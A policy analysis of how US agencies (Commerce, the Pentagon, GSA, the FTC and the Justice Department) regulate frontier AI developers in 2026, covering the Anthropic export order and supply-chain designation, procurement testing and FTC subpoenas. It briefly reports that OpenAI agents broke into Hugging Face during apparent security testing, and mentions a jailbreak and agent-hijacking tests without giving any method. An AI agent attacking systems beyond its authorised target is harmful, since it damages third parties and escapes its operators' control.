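The available accounts all describe a request. BIS is not known to have sent OpenAI a letter, and the company needed no license, so the approval had no legal effect. OpenAI could have launched on 26 June without breaking any known order. It complied but said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Altman accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

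But BIS could have tried to stop the launch with a letter like the one Anthropic received. Kessler made this point to Congress in July, when a member asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". For a time, both models also went only to named organizations. Commerce listed those that could have Mythos 5, and OpenAI gave the government the names of those that would get GPT-5.6.

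### Whether the administration bypassed the Center

Transformer calls the Center "only peripherally involved" in both cases. The evidence on the Anthropic order mostly supports this, but according to some testimony, the Center played a central role.

The Center was probably already familiar with Fable when Amazon called. It apparently tested the model a few days before the order, and Anthropic says that the government helped test the safeguards in the weeks before launch, though it doesn't name the agency. It is much less clear whom the Center told. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities, but no public record shows that he briefed Lutnick or the White House before the order. Cai and Haslett don't list him among the participants in Friday's calls, and the agency that reportedly checked Amazon's findings was the NSA.

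Kessler, who was defending a decision he had helped to make, testified however that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this function belonged elsewhere in the department and named the Center. But in S&P Global's account, he didn't say that the Center had examined Amazon's jailbreak or recommended the order.

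The Center's role in the talks about restoring access was clearer. Fall led meetings, and Anthropic says that the Center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Only Anthropic has reported this finding, and it doesn't say when the researchers tested the old safeguards. If they had already reached that conclusion before 12 June, the department restricted the models despite its own experts' view.

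The Center's findings may have helped Lutnick justify lifting the order, but so may the new classifier, Anthropic's promises, or pressure from Bessent and Wiles. Officials clearly used the Center's staff after the order, but nothing public shows that its findings changed the decision to impose or lift it. There is even less evidence for GPT-5.6, because no public account describes what the Center found or told anyone.

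### Export law as an emergency brake

The best argument for using export law is that it was available. An official who believes a publicly sold model can help China's military intelligence can't wait for Congress or months of rulemaking, and neither the Center nor the voluntary review can stop a sale. A letter can stop one within hours, and the department can withdraw it just as quickly. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face, and Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about foreign military intelligence some factual basis. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

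The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That is a good objection to controls on downloadable models, but Anthropic ran Fable on servers it controlled and switched the model off in less than five hours.

The order's distinction between Americans and foreigners is a more serious problem. The order removed the danger only because Anthropic couldn't check nationality and so couldn't carry it out as written. If the company had been able to, it could have obeyed the order and left the jailbreak open to American criminals. It would also have had to lock out foreign researchers on its own staff, some of whom it might have needed to fix the flaw.

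It also set a bad precedent for other developers. Anthropic had let the government test Fable before release, and CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argues that restricting the model anyway was at odds with the administration's voluntary policy. Other developers can't learn from a private letter what would have satisfied officials. An unnamed administration official told Politico that a long dispute would mean "every model going forward needs to ask the government's permission".

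Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly way to use the same law. BIS could identify the technical features of a model that concern it and publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category on its control list, so that every developer would know which models were covered. But a published control, like a letter, would not settle whether remote use is an export. The government would need a court ruling or a law such as the Remote Access Security Act to settle that.

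## The Pentagon's technology office and government purchasing

As a large customer, the Pentagon can set conditions by contract that a regulator would need a statute to impose. It can require a security test, for example, or a model without certain limits on its use. It can also pass its conditions on to its suppliers, which buy AI themselves. Developers that dislike the terms can look for other buyers, and the Pentagon has no say over what they sell to the public. But the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, which began in March 2026, is still in force, while the Commerce Department's export order lasted 18 days.

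### Emil Michael's office and the CDAO

The Pentagon (officially the Defense Department, with "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025) has put most of its AI work under Emil Michael, a former Uber executive. He is the under secretary for research and engineering and the department's chief technology officer. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs AI and data platforms and buys frontier models, reports to him.

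The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) traces the office back to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up under its chief information officer in 2018. In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, replaced that center with the CDAO and had the new office report directly to her. Her successor, Steve Feinberg, moved it under Michael on 14 August 2025, as the CDAO (2025) confirmed. According to Breaking Defense, Feinberg's memo gave Michael 60 days to write an AI strategy for the whole department, three months to propose changes to the CDAO's charter, and 120 days to recommend what to do with Advana and the Maven Smart System, two data platforms that senior commanders rely on.

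The Congressional Research Service calls the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the 2018 center, said it sent troops the message that "this isn't a priority". Budget requests since then suggest that AI remained a priority, but the office did lose its direct line to the deputy secretary. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said this had reduced its influence. Congress therefore required the unit's director to report directly to the secretary in the defense act for fiscal 2024. Secretary Pete Hegseth still "operationally aligned" the unit under Michael in a later overhaul, according to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*. The research agency DARPA and the CDAO, now headed by Cameron Stanley, belong to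 the same group.

| | Michael's wider office | CDAO | The Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | New military technology; oversees test facilities | AI models that the Pentagon uses | Frontier models, before and after release |
| Buys | Research and prototypes | Frontier models and data platforms | Computing and research for its own tests |
| Sets standards for | The Pentagon's AI strategy | Commercial AI models inside the Pentagon | Anyone who chooses to follow them |

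(The NSA, which runs the classified review of unreleased models, is also part of the Pentagon but doesn't report to Michael.)

In 2025 the CDAO awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four frontier developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Mondaq's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees Versions of FY 2026 NDAA*. The total could reach $800 million, or 80 times the Center's yearly appropriation, though the Pentagon may spend much less. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports. That is about 1,700 times the $27 million the administration wanted for the Center that year, though the money would not fund tests and depends on a separate budget bill that may not pass.

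### What Congress has told the Pentagon to test

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, signed on 18 December 2025, gives the Pentagon a clearer statutory duty to assess AI models than any other federal department has. Section 1533, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), requires a team headed by the CDAO's chief to "develop a standardized assessment framework" for models the department uses and to write guidelines for evaluating models it is considering buying.

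| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose organizations to lead on AI in each area of the department's work |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing every major AI system |
| 31 December 2030 | Close the team, after naming a successor |

A "major" system has at least 500 users a year and is part of an information system whose failure would do serious harm. Systems used only for research don't count. The framework has to cover performance, security, test procedures, compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles, and documentation of how a model was developed. The documentation requirement is the part of the section most likely to affect companies, because the Pentagon would have to get much of that documentation from the developer. But the section doesn't forbid the Pentagon to buy or keep a model that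 does badly.

The framework must also include procedures for using "assessments of artificial intelligence models conducted by Executive agencies other than the Department". The Center's results could therefore count toward the Pentagon's own requirements, which would save both agencies some work. But Congress didn't name the Center, and it left the choice of assessments to the Pentagon.

Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1512, which requires a policy against threats such as jailbreaks and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), and section 1513, which mandates security requirements for the AI the department buys. Section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies to write testing standards for common uses of AI. Section 1535 creates a steering committee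 on advanced AI, which must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act and note that many aim to speed up adoption.

The act's firmest rule on purchases, section 1532, bars the Pentagon from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, its parent company High Flyer, and developers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research or counterterrorism. The ban does not depend on test results, so it applies regardless of how DeepSeek's models performed in the Center's tests.

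Congress had still not enacted a defense authorization act for fiscal 2027 in early December 2026. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the negotiations as focused on chip exports to China after a scandal at Nvidia. On 4 December, Eastland reported that leaders had agreed to include three chip bills but had not released the final text (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The innovation proposals in the summer's drafts included frameworks for supply chain risk (Field, 2026), a subject that the dispute with Anthropic had made urgent.

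### The designation of Anthropic

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. According to the company's court petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarizes, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. The $200 million contract followed in July. In September, during negotiations over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for everyday work, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses".

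Anthropic says it agreed to drop all but two restrictions, which covered mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that today's models are too unreliable to run such weapons, and that his exceptions concerned broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). The Pentagon replied that a supplier shouldn't limit what the armed forces may lawfully do with software they have bought.

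On 27 February 2026, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth made a formal finding on 3 March, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them on Pentagon work.

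The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and the difference between them decided the court cases. Each lets officials exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk", but they define the risk differently:

- **10 U.S.C. 3252** covers the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system.
- **41 U.S.C. 4713**, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies to "any person", not only an adversary. Its list of acts is similar but adds the extraction of data and ends with "or otherwise manipulate" instead of "subvert".

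Anthropic challenged the use of the first statute in a federal court in California and won in August. Judge Rita Lin held that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith isn't an adversary engaged in sabotage. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), she also found that the Pentagon violated the First Amendment by acting from a "desire to make a public example" of Anthropic. She issued a permanent injunction against that designation.

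Challenges under the second statute go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and that this counts as manipulating the product. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but held that the statute's application depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

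Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile or deceptive acts and should take its meaning from them. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike. The words "any person" give the majority some support, since Congress could have written "adversary" instead. But they can equally refer to a corrupt employee at a friendly supplier, so they don't show that Congress meant to include terms that a company openly negotiates.

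Lawyers writing about the ruling mostly worry about its reach. The National Law Review points out that a company might now be a supply chain risk because it can cut off an online software customer that doesn't pay, or because it can change its product through updates, as most developers can. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court was satisfied that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

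The two courts also disagree about the motive. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and the ban, because the Pentagon had kept doing business with the company through years of such statements and acted only when contract talks failed. That inference is reasonable, but OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Pentagon has not treated OpenAI as a risk. The two companies' contracts may differ in wording or in who decides what counts as a breach. If they do not, it is hard to explain the ban by the limits alone.

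Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. It also objected that the Pentagon had not given it the notice and chance to respond that the statute normally gives a supplier. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026), and the court does not seem to have ruled since. Full courts seldom rehear cases, but a dissent and a conflicting decision in California improve Anthropic's chances.

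Until a court or the Pentagon changes it, the second designation binds defense contractors. A standard clause in their contracts prohibits excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract". The clause clearly covers an engineer who uses Claude to write code for a missile, but it is less clear whether it covers a personnel system that runs on Claude. Some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. The ruling doesn't exclude the company from the rest of the federal government.

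Replacing Anthropic's models took the Pentagon longer than planned. Michael told reporters on 10 September, about six months after the order, that roughly 90% of classified work had moved to other developers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reports his view that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on any single model. That is a good reason to have several suppliers, but not to exclude one of them. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT versions much better than Claude, though he had a strong incentive to say so. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. Much of that difference probably comes from the restrictions on government systems.

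### The same models in the Center's laboratory

The Center's agreement with Anthropic continued throughout. The Center's researchers tested Fable and its safeguards in June, three months after the designation. The NSA has experimented with Mythos even though it is part of the department that excluded the company. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", which the government as a whole was handling. On 3 December, according to CNA, Anthropic and other companies met the administration's AI task force, of which Michael is a member.

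The law allows all of this. The designation governs what the Pentagon and its contractors use, and an agency can sensibly test a product that another agency refuses to buy. The Center, for example, tests Chinese models that the Pentagon is barred from using. An agency might have more reason to test a model if it thinks the developer is unreliable.

The government contradicts itself about Anthropic, since one department calls the company a danger to national security while another relies on its help to protect national security. The Center's findings played no known part in the designation and couldn't easily have changed it. Hegseth complained that Claude refuses some tasks by design. A test can measure how often Claude refuses, but whether a supplier may build in such refusals depends on contract terms.

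Michael's explanation has also varied. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, he told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk because its terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". Those limits are much broader than the two that Anthropic says remained when talks collapsed. He may have been describing its ordinary terms of service.

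The dispute could also undermine the one arrangement in section 1533 under which the two agencies would work together. The CDAO could use the Center's assessments of Claude in its own framework, but not while the ban lasts. Until then, it would rely on the Center mainly for assessments of models from Anthropic's competitors.

### Civilian purchasing

Civilian agencies buy much of their technology through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government. Its USAi platform lets agencies try out AI models in a secure environment before they commit to one. In March 2026, the Center signed a memorandum of understanding with GSA, which NIST announced in *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). Under the agreement, the Center helps GSA and other agencies work out how to measure a model's performance and security in the tasks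 their employees do. The Center and GSA are also writing guidelines for testing models before agencies adopt them, and building tools to measure how well the models work afterwards.

This differs from the Center's national security work. An agency that wants to summarize letters from taxpayers needs to know whether the summaries are accurate and has little use for a score on hacking challenges. NIST's announcement does not require a model to pass a test by the Center before GSA offers it on USAi.

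The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, writes the general rules, including two memoranda from April 2025. Under M-25-21, an agency that wants to use AI for a "high-impact" purpose, such as deciding who receives benefits, must first test the system and assess its likely effects, though the agency's chief AI officer can waive these steps. Under M-25-22, which covers purchases, agencies are to avoid dependence on one vendor, prefer American products, and stop vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without permission.

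A third OMB memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, carries out Trump's order against what he calls "woke AI". Contracts for language models must commit the vendor to truthfulness and ideological neutrality, which makes the model's behavior a condition of sale. Vendors must also provide documents describing the model and its acceptable uses. The rule relies mainly on what vendors disclose, and none of the three memoranda requires a test by the Center.

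### How a test could become a condition of sale

An agency can require one of the Center's tests without a new law. Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs wants an AI agent to read and sort veterans' email. Strangers could try to hijack the agent by email, so the department could require bidders to submit their agents to the Center's hijacking test and reach a certain score. A developer could refuse, but then it could not win the contract. Federal competition law limits such conditions to what the agency needs, and a losing bidder could protest that the test was irrelevant. The department could reasonably answer that the agent must resist hijacking because it would read email from strangers.

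OMB could apply the condition across the government through a memorandum, or the agencies that write the Federal Acquisition Regulation could add a standard clause, usually after public comment. GSA could ask for an assessment result before it lists a model on USAi. The Pentagon is closest to having a legal basis for such a condition, because section 1533 already requires it to plan for other agencies' assessments and section 1513 calls for security requirements in purchases. It has until June 2027 to decide how much weight to give those assessments.

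The Center isn't ready for such a role. Developers release new versions every few weeks, and an office with about $10 million a year could not test each one for every buyer. Its agreements also keep results confidential, so a contracting officer would need the developer's consent to see them. Developers might share less with the Center if a bad result could cost them sales. The Center could avoid part of the problem by publishing a test that accredited private laboratories run at the vendor's expense.

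Purchasing conditions would work best for risks that fall on the buyer, such as hijacking or leaked data. They would work much less well against the use of AI to build biological weapons. That risk comes from people outside government, so an agency would struggle to justify the condition as part of its own needs. Developers can also make a special version for government customers, as Anthropic did with Claude. The government version could pass every test while the public version, which a terrorist would use, remained unchanged.

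The dispute with Anthropic shows that the government's pressure as a buyer has limits. The company gave up business that it values in the billions rather than remove two restrictions, and investors still valued it at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. A developer would probably agree more readily to a test, which would take some staff time and might produce an embarrassing score. But a developer that sells little to the government, or that gives its model away for anyone to download, would have little or no government business to lose.

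## Investigation and enforcement by the FTC and the Justice Department

A developer without federal customers can ignore the government's purchasing terms, but it still has to answer to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and to the Justice Department. Unlike the Center, both can demand a company's documents and sworn testimony and ask a court to enforce those demands. Neither approves models before release, so they usually act after a model, or a claim about one, has caused problems.

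### What the FTC can prohibit and demand

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act (15 U.S.C. 45) prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under long-standing FTC policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim when making it, so a claim can be deceptive simply because the company had no evidence for it.

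A practice can be unfair even if the company told the truth about it. To be unfair, it must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, in The News International, notes that the FTC has used section 5 against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure consumers' data. The FTC could try the same approach with a developer whose badly contained AI agent takes personal data from another company's website. The people affected never chose to use the agent, so they couldn't have avoided the harm. The FTC would have more trouble showing that the harm outweighed the benefits, because the developer would say it was running the agent to make its models safer.

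One of the FTC's two main ways to get information is an order under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act. Such an order requires a company to answer written questions for a study with no specific law enforcement purpose, as National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders* explains. In January 2024 the FTC sent these orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later.

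To investigate possible violations, the FTC uses a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. It can require documents, written answers and testimony, including from people and organizations that the FTC doesn't suspect of anything. The recipient can petition the FTC to limit or cancel the demand. If the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

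Many cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts conditions, usually without admitting that it broke the law. The FTC publishes the proposed order for 30 days of public comment before making it final. These orders commonly last 20 years, and a company that violates one can owe up to $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate.

### A false claim about safety testing

Suppose a developer advertises a new AI agent to small businesses as "independently tested against hijacking", but nobody outside the company has tested it. The FTC could demand the developer's test reports, its contracts with outside testers and the marketing staff's emails. The agency would have to show that the company made the claim, that it was likely to mislead a reasonable customer, and that it was material. This would be fairly easy, because the FTC presumes that express claims are material and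 counts small businesses as consumers.

The case would be harder if an outside firm had spent two days testing an earlier version. The FTC would then have to show what a reasonable customer understands by "independently tested". If the claim appeared only in a system card, the developer could argue that hardly any customers read the card and that the claim influenced nobody's purchase.

If the FTC won or the developer settled, the order could require the developer to stop making the claim, notify its customers, keep evidence for future claims and report regularly on its compliance. In data security cases, the FTC has often required an outside assessment every two years as well. A similar condition could require the developer to have its agents tested for 20 years, though no statute requires developers in general to do this. The FTC would have to connect the condition to the violation, which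 it could easily do in this example.

The FTC would find it harder to make the developer pay. It normally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the commission cannot obtain refunds through the injunction suits it had long used to get them. It can still seek refunds by first winning an administrative order and then proving in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC could probably prove this against a company that fabricated a safety test, but getting the money would take years.

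A developer that made the same false claim to win a federal contract would risk much more. The Justice Department could sue under the False Claims Act and recover three times the government's loss, plus penalties, if it showed that the company knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

### Two earlier cases

In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of claiming without evidence that its product was free of racial and gender bias and among the most accurate on the market. The complaint cited NIST tests in which the company's algorithms did not rank among the top hundred and had different error rates for different groups. IntelliVision settled, and the FTC made the order final in January 2025. The order prohibits such claims unless the company has reliable tests to support them, and the FTC is not known to have withdrawn it.

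The second case involved Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could produce detailed customer reviews from almost no information. The FTC alleged that users could post large numbers of fake reviews online. In 2024 Rytr accepted a consent order that banned it from selling a review-generating service. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025, citing the AI Action Plan's instruction to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation.

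Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted for the IntelliVision case and against the Rytr case as a commissioner. He seems more willing to punish a company for lying about its product than for what customers might do with it. Today's FTC would therefore be more likely to pursue a company for a false claim about testing than for a model that criminals misuse.

### The inquiry into AI developers

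On 30 September 2026 a senior FTC official told Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into the dangers AI may pose to consumers. BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, names Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit research group that works with the Center. The official said that the FTC had concerns about the companies before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, but that the attack made the matter more urgent.

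It is unclear when the inquiry began. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that it began before OpenAI's disclosure of the attack in July. *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA* (ChannelNews) reports that an official told the New York Post at the end of September that Ferguson had started it a few weeks earlier.

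On 14 October, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to a person familiar with the inquiry, cited by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*, each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The same person said that outside AI organizations would receive demands later. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency had subpoenaed both companies, but would not discuss the inquiry further (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

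The demands are not public, but Anthropic described the one it received in its IPO filing. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, lists the subjects as consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. These subjects fit Curi's account. By asking for marketing materials and records of incidents, the FTC can compare what a company told customers with what it knew, which is how it would build a deception case.

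The FTC then demanded on 26 October that Anthropic executives testify. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not confirm whether OpenAI's executives were among them, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Under a civil investigative demand, executives would answer questions from FTC staff, normally in private, although CBS News had written that they might have to testify before Congress.

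As of 4 November, the FTC had not announced a case against either company or a date for the testimony, and there has been no sign of a case since. Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and require changes to the design of its models.

METR is a nonprofit, and the FTC Act mostly exempts true nonprofits from section 5, so the agency probably wants it as a witness rather than a target. Anthropic and OpenAI had both used METR to analyze incidents involving their AI agents, and its records may show what the companies knew and when.

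In September, Ferguson suggested that developers who instruct agents to carry out cybersecurity tests that end in hacks should be liable for the harm. According to Infobae, he told Reuters that the logs showed agents following instructions, not acting by themselves. If he is right, a developer can hardly blame the agent's unpredictability. It could still argue that it told the agent to attack a practice target and the agent chose the wrong one. The dispute would then be about whether the developer had taken reasonable precautions.

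He doesn't seem to want to slow the industry down. Walker reports his view that the leading companies are trying to frighten Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller rivals. The official quoted by the New York Post said that the FTC was not telling the companies to stop. So the FTC might use the inquiry to seek better safeguards and accurate advertising, but there is little reason to expect it to demand a pause in development.

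### Presidential control of the FTC

Congress designed the FTC to be harder for a president to control than an ordinary department. It has up to five commissioners, who serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld that restriction.

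In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. Both sued. The district court dismissed Bedoya's claims after he resigned, but it ruled for Slaughter and restored her to office. The Supreme Court suspended that order and took the case, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court rules FTC removal protections are unconstitutional, overruling Humphrey’s executor* (2026).

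On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the removal restriction is unconstitutional. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as writing that "the President may remove his subordinates at will". The Court left open a possible exception for agencies that exercise no executive power, but the FTC doesn't qualify because it investigates companies and takes them to court.

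Trump can now fire a commissioner for opening a case he dislikes or for refusing to open one he wants. The statute still limits each party to three commissioners, but it does not require him to appoint anyone from the other party. The FTC voted 2 to 0 in October to order nine companies to report on personalized pricing, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*. Only Ferguson and Commissioner Mark Meador, both Republicans, took part.

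The FTC was already following the president's instructions before the ruling. A February 2025 executive order bound independent agencies to the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law, and the FTC later reversed the Rytr order in line with the AI Action Plan. Ferguson also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

None of this proves that Trump ordered the AI inquiry or will decide how it ends. The FTC still needs evidence, and it must go to court if a company resists. But companies that want the inquiry dropped now have a reason to lobby the White House, and those that have quarreled with the administration have reason to doubt the FTC's motives. Anthropic warned in its filing that it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny, according to Infobae.

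### From suing states to prosecuting misuse

The Justice Department created its first AI task force to sue states, not to investigate developers. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, in which he argued that a "patchwork" of state AI laws was holding back American companies, especially new ones, and told the attorney general to set up a team to challenge those laws. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, did so on 9 January 2026 in a memorandum to all employees, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, describes challenging state laws as the team's primary mandate.

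An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, one argument planned in Bondi's memo was that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law on the sale of pork even though out-of-state farmers bore most of the costs. The department can also argue that a state law conflicts with a federal one, but there is no general federal AI law.

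As part of this effort, the December order also told the FTC to explain when a state law that makes a developer alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deception. Even if the federal government defeats state laws written specifically for AI, state attorneys general may still be able to sue under much older consumer protection laws. On 14 October, the day of the FTC's demands, eight states used such laws to sue OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users about the safety of ChatGPT.

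Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, folded the January group into a new Super Intelligence Task Force on 13 October. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the department announced it on 5 November and promised to keep AI from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". The task force takes over the January group's open matters and staff, according to ExecutiveGov. Two of Blanche's senior officials, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, lead it, and its members come from the FBI and from divisions including antitrust, fraud and national security.

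A law firm's account in the National Law Review quotes the memorandum's six tasks. The task force is to:

- organize the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI;
- keep investigations by different offices from getting in each other's way;
- recommend which cases deserve priority;
- serve as the main contact for the Super Intelligence Force and other agencies;
- continue the January group's work and coordinate civil lawsuits that the department brings;
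- write guidance on prosecutions and on judging companies' compliance measures, and advise on legislation.

The memorandum mainly concerns the misuse of American AI by groups such as foreign governments, criminal organizations and fraudsters. It also mentions "corporate actors" engaged in unlawful conduct, a term that could include AI developers. Weiss said the department wants to strengthen routine reporting on AI's risks and press companies to maintain internal safeguards. The same task force can therefore sue a state for regulating a developer too heavily and help investigate that developer for breaking federal law. The law allows both, but the task force's leaders will have to decide how to divide their lawyers' time between the two.

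### When prosecutors notify the task force

Under the memorandum, the department's divisions and the 93 US attorneys, who lead federal prosecutions around the country, should notify the task force about AI cases when it asks them to. They should do this when they seek to open an investigation and again before they bring charges or finalize a settlement.

For example, a US attorney in Ohio might suspect a gang of using an AI agent to break into hospital computers. If the task force has asked for notice of such cases, her office would tell it that it wants to open an investigation. The task force might reply that the FBI and prosecutors in Texas are already investigating the same gang. Her office would notify the task force again before asking a grand jury for charges.

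Prosecutors can skip the notice in urgent situations, such as an imminent threat to public safety or a risk of losing evidence. If the gang were about to shut down a hospital or wipe its servers, the Ohio office could act first. The memorandum says the process should not slow cases down but leaves the details to the task force.

It does not appear to require the task force's approval. The National Law Review article still expects some delay, and notes that defense lawyers gain another office in Washington to approach. The second effect seems more important. The attorney general could always overrule a US attorney, but now his senior officials may hear about an AI case early enough to discourage it quietly. This would help a developer with allies in the administration more than it would help a ransomware gang.

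### The Center's results as evidence

Either agency could probably use the Center's test results, although neither is known to have done so for a frontier model. The nearest precedent is the IntelliVision case, in which the FTC cited NIST test results against a company that had voluntarily submitted its algorithms. But NIST routinely publishes its facial recognition results, so vendors know the risk when they take part. A frontier developer gives the Center an unreleased model on the understanding that most of the findings will stay private.

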